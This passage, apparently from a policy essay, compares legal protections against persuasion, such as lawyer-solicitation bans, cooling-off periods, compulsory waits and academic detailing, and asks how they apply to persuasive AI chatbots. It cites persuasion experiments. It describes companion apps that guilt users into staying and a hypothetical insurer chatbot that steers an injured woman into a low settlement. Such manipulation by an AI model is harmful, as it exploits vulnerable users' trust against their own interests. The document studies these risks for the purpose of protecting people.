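Marshall agreed that Ohralik deserved punishment but worried about bans on lawyers approaching people honestly and without pressure. Such bans do the most harm to people who have no lawyer friends to tell them their rights, and to small law practices that depend on individual clients.

Kennedy added that accident victims may need someone to find witnesses immediately, and that Florida's rule left the other side's insurance adjusters free to call them and offer a settlement. The majority replied that victims could find lawyers through television, billboards and the telephone directory, and that nobody had identified a case in which the 30-day wait caused this sort of harm. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, since a person who settles for too little because she doesn't know her rights wouldn't know to complain.

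It would be fairer to keep both sides away. The limits on insurers in New York and Kansas partly do this. For 45 days after an airline crash, U.S. federal law forbids both lawyers and potential parties to a lawsuit from making unsolicited contact with injured passengers or victims' relatives about a claim.

There is little evidence on how well these bans work. *Still Odious After All These Years* (Mine, 2004) reported that the North Carolina State Bar regularly heard of lawyers calling or visiting people uninvited. The reports usually came second-hand, and the person contacted rarely remembered the lawyer's name.

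### Is text really easy to disregard?

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules for lawyers, which each state can adopt or change. Its Model Rule 7.3 bans soliciting by "live person-to-person contact" when the lawyer's financial gain is a significant motive. This covers meetings, phone calls and other live audio or video. A lawyer may still approach:

- another lawyer
- a relative, close friend, or previous client or business contact
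- someone who routinely buys that kind of legal service for a business

Even then, the lawyer must leave people alone once they ask, and may not use coercion, duress or harassment.

Since 2018 the rule has exempted chat rooms, text messages and other writing that people "may easily disregard". Gleason (2018) explains in *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules* that such messages let the reader pause before answering, or not answer. A document from the Colorado Judicial Branch makes a similar argument and adds that people now routinely ignore calls from unfamiliar numbers.

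States differ on this point. The Minnesota Legislature publishes a version with the ABA's exemption, but the Ohio State Bar Association's *Rule 7.3* bans "real-time electronic contact", and the *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* regulate contact made in a "live or electronically interactive manner".

The ABA is right that most people ignore texts. Only about 1% of voters replied to the AI assistant in Wisconsin. But the exemption also rests on the assumption that people who do reply are protected because text puts little pressure on them. Hackenburg's participants were reading text and could stop to think before each answer, yet the AI changed their views more than expert humans did, without using anything the ABA would call pressure.

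A low reply rate is also less of an obstacle for an AI than for a human. Florida lawyers used to write to 280,000 accident victims and relatives each year. If a firm texted all of them and 1% replied, it would have 2,800 conversations to hold. At 14 minutes each, these would take one lawyer about 650 hours, while an AI could hold them all in an afternoon.

Texas's wording draws a better line than the ABA's. Brennan's argument that a reader can put a letter away in a drawer works because a letter can't respond to the reader's doubts. Since a chatbot can respond to them, the law should treat it more like a visitor than a letter.

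### When the AI speaks first

If the insurer's chatbot texted the young woman two days after the crash, neither protection would apply. The rules for lawyers don't cover insurers, and New York's 15-day rule is about entering a hospital, so it wouldn't cover a text message.

If a law firm's AI texted her instead, the Model Rule would allow it. It is less clear whether the rule would allow an AI phone call, because an AI voice may not count as "person-to-person" contact. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 501*, on people who solicit for a lawyer, quotes a definition that covers contact "by or on behalf of" the lawyer. So if the rule does cover AI calls, a firm couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Federal telephone law is stricter. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices, which callers generally may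 not use without the recipient's consent.

A state could close the gap by forbidding any company to have an AI start a conversation about a claim with someone it knows has been injured, until 30 days after the injury. The ban would cover both insurers and law firms. Each could still send one letter with its contact details and the main facts, so the injured person would learn that she might have a claim. The ban has a reasonable chance of surviving the commercial-speech test because it is short and leaves other ways to inform her. The Supreme Court's later decision against a limit on drug marketing, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), makes this less certain.

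### When she opened the chat for another reason

Suppose she asks a general AI assistant how to sleep with her leg in traction. It gives her some advice, then recommends a law firm that pays the assistant's operator for new clients. She chose the assistant and when to use it, but only to ask about sleep. She couldn't have talked to her sister first about hiring a lawyer, because she didn't know the subject would come up.

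Bar guidance on chatbots has mostly dealt with people who visit a law firm's own website. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the Florida Bar told firms to make clear to prospective clients that they are talking to an AI program. It also warned that an overly welcoming chatbot might give legal advice by mistake. This guidance doesn't help people who never went looking for a law firm.

Under the Model Rule, replying to a request for information isn't solicitation. That exception makes sense only for the information requested, so if an AI assistant changes the subject unprompted, the law should treat that as a new approach to the user. But the law shouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning that the user may have a claim and a deadline for making it. The rule Ohio used to discipline Ohralik suggests a compromise in which the assistant may volunteer the facts, but its operator may not earn anything from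 what the user does about them.

Some companies have set their own limits. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would keep them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. But a company can drop such a policy at any time, and this one covers advertisements more clearly than recommendations within an answer.

Judging by Kalla's eight-week experiment, unprompted persuasion may have little effect by itself. Openly persuasive conversations moved opinions far more, so the greater risk is that a passing remark leads someone into one.

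### After months of conversation

The Model Rule exempts people who already have a relationship with the lawyer. In the official comment that Gleason enclosed, the ABA reasons that a lawyer is much less likely to take advantage of a friend or former client. This is plausible for humans, who would have to face the friend afterwards. English courts are more suspicious of trusted people who gain from a deal, as *Etridge* shows.

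The English approach suits AI better. After months of nightly conversations, a companion chatbot may know what a user fears and how she makes decisions, and she may have come to trust it. It could also be the "friend" she consults about other people's offers. Its operator doesn't have to face her if it gives her bad advice.

She may also find it hard to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that several popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure to stay, such as guilt or hints about what they would miss.

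New York and California have new laws on AI companions, but neither limits what a companion may persuade its user to buy or sign. New York's, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and must have a plan for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Under California's, in force since January 2026, operators who know a user is a minor must also remind them to take a break and take steps against showing them sexually explicit material. California's law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary insurer's chatbot.

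Some lawmakers wanted to keep minors away from companion chatbots altogether. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. He feared it would amount to a total ban. That same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed a federal ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18.

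For adults, it would make more sense to block an AI companion's sales pitches than to block access to the companion, since some people value these conversations and losing them could cause distress. A law could forbid a companion from recommending any serious transaction that its operator gains from. The operator could still advertise outside the relationship.

### Why political persuasion is different

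American law makes it much harder to keep political persuaders away from vulnerable people. On the day it ruled against Ohralik, the Supreme Court protected a lawyer who had offered a sterilised Medicaid patient free representation by the American Civil Liberties Union. The lawyer was pursuing a cause instead of a fee, and the Court treated her offer as political expression.

A law that restricts political messages because of their content normally has to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against publishing editorials on election day urging people to vote a particular way. A ban on chatbots discussing candidates in the month before an election would probably fail too, even if there were good evidence that the chatbots changed votes.

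Rules that limit a means of contact for everyone are more likely to survive a court challenge. When political groups challenged the federal ban on robocalls to mobile phones, the US Supreme Court in 2020 struck down an exception for collecting government debts but left the ban in place for other callers, including campaigns. A rule requiring consent before any AI phones someone is therefore more likely to survive than one aimed at political AI.

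Courts have not settled how far free-speech protections cover what an AI produces. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court decided the question in that case. Even if a chatbot has no free-speech rights, the people who run it and those who want to hear from it may still have them.

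### How a ban on contact fares on the four conditions

Of the four conditions, bans on contact depend least on having someone who can match the persuader. A ban would work as well against a stronger AI as against those measured so far, provided the AI couldn't reach the person it protects some other way. But once a temporary ban ends, she is no better at resisting the AI than before, unless she has used the time to talk to someone.

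Someone must be accountable for breaking the ban, as when a state suspends a lawyer or fines an insurer. If a chatbot's operator is anonymous, phone companies and messaging services could still block some of the chatbot's messages.

In Ohralik's day, human limits on speed and reach gave accident victims much of their protection. He learned of the accident by chance, eleven days late, and had to drive to each house. An AI could search public accident reports as they appeared and write to everyone named in them, so a bar association that waits for complaints would act far too late. Regulators would need to inspect operators' records of whom their systems contact.

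A ban on uninvited contact protects the target without her having to do anything, which matters if she is in pain or on strong medication. But it doesn't protect her when she starts the conversation herself, for example by asking the insurer's chatbot whether the cheque is fair.

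## Cooling-off periods and compulsory waiting

The law can put time between a conversation with a seller and a binding decision, even when the customer started the conversation. A right to cancel lets the customer sign at once and gives them a few days to undo the deal, but they stay bound if they do nothing. A compulsory wait stops the seller from completing the deal until the period is over and the customer has said yes again, so a customer who does nothing is not bound.

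### The main rules for sales

The best-known American right to cancel comes from the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The rule, in force since 1974, covers most sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home, and most sales of $130 or more in temporary places such as a hotel room or fairground. According to the FTC's advice to consumers, a buyer has until midnight on the third business day to cancel, without giving a reason. The seller must tell her of this right and give her two copies of a cancellation form. If she mails one in time, the seller has ten days to refund her. The rule doesn't cover insurance, or anything sold entirely online, by mail or by phone, so it wouldn't cover most sales by a chatbot.

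European Union law gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or away from the seller's premises. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery. If the seller doesn't tell buyers about this right, they can have up to 12 more months to withdraw. Since June 2026, websites that sell to consumers have also had to include a withdrawal function, so buyers can cancel without discussing it with anyone.

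Britain and Australia make sellers of some add-on insurance wait before completing a sale. Britain's rule, introduced in 2015, applies to guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell along with the car. If the car is stolen or destroyed in a crash, GAP insurance covers some or all of the difference between the ordinary insurer's payout and what the owner paid or still owes. The dealer must give the customer written information and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. The dealer can complete it sooner only if the customer gets in touch the next day. Australia has required a four-day wait for most add-on insurance since 2021.

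The United States nearly required a waiting period for some home loans. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security. The final law instead gave borrowers three days to cancel, and the official report on the compromise didn't explain the change.

### Why time should help

Lawmakers created cooling-off periods with door-to-door salesmen in mind. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014) collects testimony from the American hearings, where witnesses described salesmen who stayed until people signed just to get rid of them. One encyclopedia company's script had the salesman give away a 20-volume library and charge only for keeping it up to date, at 9 cents a day for ten years. By the time he suggested paying five times as fast, out of pocket change, the customer had agreed to spend about $330.

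After the encyclopedia salesman left, the customer would no longer feel flattered or worry about being rude, and he wouldn't be there to answer her doubts. She could work out the total price, check what other encyclopedias cost, or ask her husband.

### Few people cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever used it, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of buyers did. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, no respondent who had bought from a door-to-door seller, or in a similar way, had used the agency's cooling-off rule to cancel.

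The right to cancel may be useful even though few buyers use it. Most of the buyers in the 1981 survey were very satisfied, and very few had been unhappy within the three days. Sovern suggested in an interview with Marketplace (2024) that sellers may also have improved their offers because buyers can back out. But if few people cancel, sellers have little reason to change. If high-pressure selling doubles a salesman's sales from 10 to 20 per 100 visits and 2% of buyers cancel, he still keeps more than 19 sales.

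Nine in ten businesses didn't take part in the 2010 survey, and those that did may have been unusually conscientious and were reporting on themselves. Even so, the results suggest an easy improvement, which is to have sellers tell customers aloud that they can cancel. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

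People have several reasons not to cancel. They value things more once they own them. When experimenters gave some people mugs and others chocolate bars, about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. Doing nothing is also easier than posting a form, and people tend to look for evidence that they chose well. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, points to the urge to return a favour and to behave consistently. A right to cancel may help the seller, since people sign more readily if they think they can change their minds, and they overestimate how likely they are to cancel.

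Australian research supports making the buyer confirm. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them again to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Under an American model law drafted in 1970, a buyer in a sale away from the seller's premises would have owed nothing until she confirmed in writing. Legislators mostly kept the ordinary right to cancel, and Atwell (2015) argues in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* that this right has lasted for reasons other than its effectiveness.

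### What the pause did to car dealers' insurance sales

The evidence on the British pause is better, because the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had sales records from before and after it. GAP insurance from dealers had been poor value, because only £10 of every £100 in premiums was paid out in claims. In a survey before the rule, 59% of buyers said they hadn't considered the insurance until the day they bought it.

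Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, estimated that dealers sold 16% to 23% fewer policies than they would have without the rule. The estimate comes from comparing GAP insurance with a product whose sales had followed a similar trend. Separate sellers charged less than half as much as dealers, but they picked up at most 13% of the lost sales. The remaining customers apparently bought no policy.

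Buyers also became more careful. The share of dealers' customers who shopped around rose from 17% to 45%, and the share who said they chose their provider because the salesperson was convincing fell from 78% to 32%. The two surveys recruited people differently, so these changes are less certain than the fall in sales. The evaluation also can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the written information. Some of the people who bought nothing may have needed the insurance.

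About four in five of the people who would have bought the insurance from a dealer still did. Nearly half of dealers' customers had made up their minds about the insurance before they bought the car. 63% remembered completing the insurance purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it, even though the rule forbids this. Some dealers may have broken the rule, but Brauner and colleagues suggest that customers may have had trouble separating the day they decided from the day they signed. For those customers, the pause only delayed the paperwork, because they had already decided in the showroom.

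The pause didn't make the insurance good value either. In 2024 the FCA asked insurers to stop selling it until they could show it was fair value, and Credit Connect's *Firms to recommence GAP insurance sales following FCA action* (2024) reports that those who resumed were paying sellers much lower commissions. Insurance Post's *FCA reveals pendulum swing in Gap payouts* reports that claims then exceeded premiums. This was partly because claims on old policies continued during the halt while few new customers were paying premiums.

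### Waiting for an operation

Some countries require a wait before cosmetic surgery. French surgeons must wait 15 days after giving a patient a written quote before operating. Since 2023, adults in Australia have had to wait at least seven days after consenting before they can book the operation or pay a deposit. Patients lose little by waiting, and surgeons have a financial interest in patients agreeing quickly.

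In the 1970s the public learned that American doctors had sterilized many poor women without real consent. Some of the women had signed the forms during labour. The federal government now requires at least 30 days between consent and the operation when it is covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The minimum falls to 72 hours in cases of premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery.

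The same rule can stop a woman who is certain she wants to be sterilized. The easiest time to operate is just after she gives birth, and she misses it if she signed the form too late. Federal law imposes no such wait on women with private insurance. Andrea Thurman and Tessa Janecek reported in 2010 that 47% of women who had asked for sterilization after giving birth and hadn't received it were pregnant again within a year, compared with 22% of women who hadn't asked. Some of the women who didn't get the operation missed it for reasons other than the wait.

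Compulsory waits before abortion have drawn the strongest objections. Supporters argue that the decision is irreversible and that partners or parents sometimes pressure women into it. Critics reply that most women have decided before they arrive, and that each extra visit takes time and money while the pregnancy advances. Sarah Roberts and colleagues studied Utah's 72-hour rule in 2016. Of 309 women they reached three weeks after a first visit, 86% had had the abortion and 8% were no longer seeking one. The women waited eight days on average, because they also had to get a second appointment. In 2023 the Netherlands replaced its compulsory five-day wait with a period that the woman and her doctor agree on.

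A compulsory wait is easiest to justify when someone profits from a quick decision and the person deciding would lose little by agreeing later. The insurer's release fits this fairly well. A two-week delay would postpone the young woman's payment, which matters if she has bills, but the insurer could pay those in the meantime without asking her to give up her claim.

### How much persuasion has to fade

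A waiting period changes a person's decision only if enough of the persuasion wears off before it ends. Suppose a conversation raises her support for signing by P points, and she needs a rise of at least m points to sign. After t days, a share s(t) of the rise remains. She will still sign if P × s(t) is at least m, so the wait changes her decision only if s(t) is less than m/P.

For example, the AI in Hackenburg's experiments moved people who later answered the follow-up survey by 12.9 points on average. If she needs a rise of 5 points to sign, a wait works only if it lasts until less than 39% of the effect is left.

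People need a longer wait after facing a stronger persuader, though perhaps not a much longer one. If the effect of persuasion halves every h days, it takes h × log₂(P/m) days to fall from its initial size P to an acceptable level m, so doubling the AI's persuasive power adds only h days. But if some share of the effect never fades, no wait is long enough against a persuader strong enough to make that share exceed m.

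In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months, with a margin of error running from roughly 3% to 26%. This doesn't reveal how much remained after three days or 14. Very different patterns of fading all lead to 14% after ten months:

| How the effect fades | Left after 3 days | After 14 days | After 1 month | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It halves every 106 days | 98% | 91% | 82% | 14% |
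| 14% is permanent and the rest halves every 17 days | 90% | 63% | 39% | 14% |
| 14% is permanent and the rest halves every day | 25% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

A three-day wait would stop her from signing in the last row, but in the first two rows she would sign even after 14 days.

### Follow-ups after days and weeks

An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an AI about politics remained after a month, which is close to the middle row. If persuasion about other subjects fades at the same rate, more than half of the effect would remain after the EU's 14-day cooling-off period, and nearly all of it after the FTC's three-day period.

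Health intentions may fade faster. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents to receive nothing, a government leaflet, or a three-minute chat with an AI that encouraged vaccination. One version of the chatbot wrote at length and the other used at most three sentences per message. Both initially raised parents' intention to vaccinate. After 15 days only the brief version still had a detectable effect, and after 45 days neither did, though the leaflet still had a small one. About a quarter of the parents didn't answer the 15-day survey, so the study may have missed a lasting effect from the longer-winded chatbot.

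In two other experiments, more of the effect remained after two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), an AI argued to one group that actions should be judged by duties and to another that they should be judged by consequences. Both groups' moral views were still shifted two weeks later. The shift had partly faded in the duty group and had not detectably faded in the other, but each group had only about 60 people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no detectable fading after 14 days among 400 people, but its AI was helping people reflect on the limits of their knowledge rather than arguing for a conclusion.

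Corrections of false beliefs can last longer still. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was better than a textbook at correcting myths, but much of this advantage had disappeared after two months.

The share of the effect left after two weeks therefore ranges from none detectable to nearly all, depending on the subject and the conversation. None of these experiments involved a contract. Researchers could easily test a cooling-off period directly by repeating the charity experiment, asking a random half of the donors to confirm their gift three days later, and counting how many did.

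### When the persuader doesn't leave

A door-to-door salesman left after his pitch, but the insurer's chatbot is still on the young woman's phone during her waiting period. If she wakes at two in the morning wondering about a second operation, she can ask it and get a good answer. If she talks to it the night before the wait ends, the effect of that conversation has only one night to fade, however long ago the first conversation was.

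Researchers know little about repeated persuasion. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes conversations between people and AI systems over four weeks, notes that existing studies often measure opinions right after a single exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effects of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI systems.

A law could bar the insurer's chatbot from discussing the settlement during the wait, or restart the wait whenever the chatbot discussed it. The chatbot could still pass on documents. Like a word limit, the rule would have to cover all of the company's chatbots. The claimant should also be able to cancel by pressing a button, as in the EU, because a chatbot that handles cancellations gets another chance to persuade her.

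Such a law couldn't reasonably stop her from asking her own AI assistant about the offer, and that assistant might repeat the insurer's argument. She may also struggle to judge the offer alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news more accurately with an AI's help, but over four weeks they got worse at judging new items without it. If she has relied on a chatbot to think through the claim, a fortnight to think alone may not be enough, which is one reason to combine the wait with independent advice.

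### Beliefs have no moment of signing

Contracts and operations have a definite point at which the law can require people to wait. People sign nothing when they come to believe that a vaccine is dangerous or a politician is corrupt, and they often can't name the day it happened. The law can delay some of the actions that follow, such as a large payment, but not what people tell their friends. A voter persuaded on the eve of an election will vote before the effect has had time to fade.

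Beliefs also affect how people use a waiting period. If the chatbot has convinced the young woman that lawyers only drag things out and take a third of the money, she won't call one during her two weeks, and she will end them knowing nothing new.

### What waiting relies on

Waiting periods depend more than the other protections on human limits to speed and reach, because they assume that the persuader will go away. That assumption already fails for the AI systems measured so far, so lawmakers would have to require the persuader's silence, which used to happen without a rule. A hypothetical stronger system might get around even an enforced silence by preparing the person beforehand, as it could before a meeting with an adviser.

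A right to cancel protects the target only if she remembers it, doubts her own decision and acts in time. A compulsory wait requires less of her, and if she must also confirm her decision afterwards, she isn't bound by it if she does nothing.

Neither a cooling-off period nor a compulsory wait needs anyone who can match the AI in argument. Both also depend less on accountability than most safeguards do, since a court can refuse to enforce a release that was signed too early even if it never finds out who ran the chatbot. That works only while the other side still needs the court's help. If someone has already sent her savings to a stranger, a right to cancel won't bring them back, and only a bank that held the payment for a few days could have stopped it.

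## Answering sales visits with independent visits

A waiting period helps only if the persuader stays away, and drug companies' sales representatives keep coming back. The doctors they visit usually know much more about medicine than the representatives do. The industry calls these visits detailing. Since about 1980, some universities and health services have sent doctors visitors who have nothing to sell and who use the same sales methods to promote evidence-based prescribing. This became known as academic detailing. Like a trial, it answers one skilled persuader with another, but no judge hears both sides together.

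### How a sales visit works

Suppose the young woman's surgeon usually prescribes a cheap generic painkiller, and a company wants him to switch to its new brand. Before visiting, the company's representative looks up what he prescribes. American pharmacies sell prescription records, with patients' names removed, to data companies, which sell reports on individual doctors to drug makers. The representative can see from these reports that he prescribes a lot of painkillers but hardly any of her company's, so she has good reason to visit him.

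Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, studied sales visits through interviews with former drug company representatives and videotapes of them. The representative typically has five to eight minutes with the doctor. She concentrates on one product and may mention a second as she leaves. She asks the doctor why he prescribes what he does to learn which argument to use. She briefly concedes what he likes about the old drug and admits a drawback of the new one that he has probably already heard about.

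Then she leaves free samples and suggests he try the drug on a few patients. At the next visit she asks how they did. Some will have improved, as they might have on any painkiller, so his own experience seems to support her case.

The sales representative may also bring lunch. The American drug industry's code of conduct has ruled out branded pens and mugs since 2009 but still allows modest meals with a presentation. Companies used to offer much more. In the 1980s, one let doctors earn free flights by putting patients on its heart drug and filling in a short form about each.

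Doctors' expertise protects them less than they tend to think. Soumerai and Avorn cite a survey in which doctors' beliefs about several drugs were closer to the advertising than to the scientific literature. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* describes doctors who attended an all-expenses-paid company symposium. They prescribed about three times as much of two of the company's drugs afterwards, but insisted the trip hadn't influenced them.

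### How much the visits change

*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010), the main review of the evidence, covers 58 studies of company information, including visits, advertisements and sponsored meetings. Most of the studies linked this information to more prescribing of the promoted drugs. Of the ten that looked at prescribing quality, five linked it to worse prescribing, four found no association and one had mixed results. Only two of the 58 were randomized trials. In both, a university or health authority had trained or instructed the representatives, so neither tested ordinary sales visits.

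Without randomization, it is hard to tell whether visits change prescribing or companies visit the doctors who already prescribe most. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues reported that American doctors who had accepted even one drug company meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often. For one blood pressure drug, their odds of choosing it over similar drugs were 70% higher. But companies may have bought meals for doctors who already liked the drug.

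*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* reports that doctors who received payments from insulin makers in 2016 had about 58 more insulin claims each in 2017 than similar doctors who received none. But from 2016 to 2017, their claims grew by only 2.4 more than the other doctors' did. Most of the gap therefore already existed in 2016, though earlier payments may have helped create it.

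The best evidence that detailing itself affects prescribing comes from hospitals that restricted it. In a 2017 study, Ian Larkin and colleagues compared doctors at 19 American academic medical centers that limited representatives' visits or gifts with similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the change. Detailed drugs' market share fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3%, while the share of drugs that were not detailed rose by 0.84 points. Prescribing changed clearly at 8 of the 11 centers that restricted both visits and gifts and enforced the rules, but at only 1 of the other 8.

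Losing about 9% of a drug's sales matters a great deal to its maker, but it also means that most prescriptions didn't depend on the visits. Written rules do little by themselves. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at two Californian universities could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policies. France tried regulating the content of visits instead, by requiring representatives to hand over approved product information. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* reports that the French health authority judged the scheme ineffective.

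### The industry's reply

Drug companies say their visits also teach doctors about new treatments, and there is some evidence for this. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* found that doctors adopted new medicines more slowly, and used them less, in places that restricted sales visits or marketing. If a new drug is better, patients in those places lose out.

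In the strongest study for the industry's side, published by George Chressanthis and colleagues in 2012, American doctors whom sales representatives could rarely see were slower to start prescribing a new kind of diabetes drug. They were also slower to cut back on an older one after regulators warned about its risks to the heart. Most of the study's authors worked for a firm that advises drug companies on sales, but the second finding is plausible because makers of rival drugs had a strong reason to publicize the warning. Milgrom and Roberts would predict this result when competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed.

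Faster adoption isn't always good for patients, though. Representatives promoted the painkiller Vioxx heavily until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Spurling and colleagues found no good evidence that company information improves prescribing overall, but they didn't rule out that it sometimes does. Competition between companies also leaves some treatments unpromoted, because hardly anybody earns enough from an old generic drug, or from advising patients to walk, to pay for sales visits.

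### Visitors with nothing to sell

Avorn and Soumerai (1983), in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, tried to fill that gap. They randomly assigned 435 doctors in four states to three groups. One group received printed material and visits from medical-school pharmacists, another received only the printed material, and the third received nothing. They wanted to reduce unnecessary prescribing of three types of drug, including propoxyphene, a painkiller that worked no better than aspirin for many patients. American regulators took propoxyphene off the market in 2010 because of its effects on the heart.

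After two short visits, doctors prescribed 14% less of these drugs than doctors who received nothing. The printed material alone made no clear difference. In the visited group, 92% of doctors agreed to see the pharmacist, which Soumerai and Avorn attribute partly to the medical school's name.

The pharmacists needed only about two days of training, during which they watched a former drug representative try to persuade a doctor who was playing hostile, indifferent and receptive customers in turn. They borrowed most of the sales visit:

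- They used prescription records to find the doctors who prescribed most of the target drugs.
- They found out why doctors were prescribing them before trying to change their minds.
- They repeated a few simple points and backed them up with attractive leaflets, which they called "unadvertisements".
- They brought up the arguments for the other side themselves.
- They always suggested something to prescribe instead.
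- They came back to ask how it had gone. A second visit was associated with twice as much change.

Finding out why doctors prescribed a drug mattered most when the cause wasn't a lack of knowledge. Some doctors knew that a circulation drug did little, but prescribed it because their patients expected a prescription. More data about the drug wouldn't have helped, so the visitors brought a leaflet with a space where the doctor could "prescribe" a programme of walks.

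The pharmacists didn't borrow the gifts, or the commissions that reward representatives for higher sales.

Later trials found smaller effects than the first one might suggest. In 2007 Mary Ann O'Brien and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of educational visits for Cochrane. Visits raised the share of prescribing decisions that followed the recommended practice by 4.8 percentage points in the typical comparison. A visit with an effect this small can still save more than it costs. If a doctor has 50 patients on an expensive drug and a visit moves 4.8% of them to an equally good one that costs $500 a year less, the visit saves $1,200 a year on average, which is probably more than it cost. Soumerai and Avorn estimated that a full-scale version of their programme would save two to three times what it cost.

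### The difference in spending

Pennsylvania has paid for academic detailing since 2005, and the American health system for veterans runs a national service. But drug companies spend far more on their own visits. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin estimated that American drug companies spent $5.6 billion on visits to prescribers in 2016, plus $13.5 billion on free samples. One of the larger federal grants for academic detailing, awarded in 2010, was worth about $11.7 million over three years. The companies' spending on visits in 2016 was more than 1,400 times the grant's average annual value, though the grant was only one of several programmes.

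Public funding can also end. Australia's NPS MedicineWise, funded mostly by the federal government, sent visitors to doctors for more than two decades. It closed after the government ended that funding in 2022.

### Why Vermont couldn't quiet the other side

A state can try to make drug companies' representatives less persuasive instead of paying for more independent visitors. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), Vermont's legislature found that prescription records let representatives choose which doctors to visit and fit the message to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". The legislature therefore banned the use of these records for marketing unless the doctor agreed, but still let researchers and the state's own academic detailing programme use them.

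In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy objected that the law let almost anyone use the records except people with a message the state disliked. Vermont had argued that detailing leads doctors to make worse and costlier decisions, and he replied that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". He held that the law failed even the ordinary test for restricting commercial speech. Justice Breyer, dissenting, saw the law as routine business regulation.

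The ruling is a serious obstacle to any American law that targets an AI for persuading too well, but it leaves states two other options. Kennedy suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would have been easier to defend, so a state might be able to stop everyone from using people's medical records to tailor an AI's arguments. A state can also answer the AI's arguments with its own.

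The opinion also points out that Vermont's visitors favoured older and cheaper drugs, which weren't always equivalent to the brands they replaced. The visitors are independent of the drug companies but not of the state, which pays for poor patients' medicine and saves money when doctors choose cheaper drugs.

### Can an AI do the visiting?

Academic detailing has always had too few visitors, but an AI could hold the same kind of conversation with millions of people. The best evidence that this could work comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to explain a theory and their reasons for believing it. An AI then answered those reasons with evidence, which produced the lasting fall in belief described earlier.

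In 2026 *Science* issued a warning about this study, summarised by Phelan in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the article described, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still show a fall of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding looks sound, but the mistakes should have been found before publication.

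*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested which parts of the conversation matter. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| What the AI did, or what people were told | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (1,290 people)** | |
| Answered their reasons with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 points |
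| Only informed them, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told that the conversation was a debate | 11.9 |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
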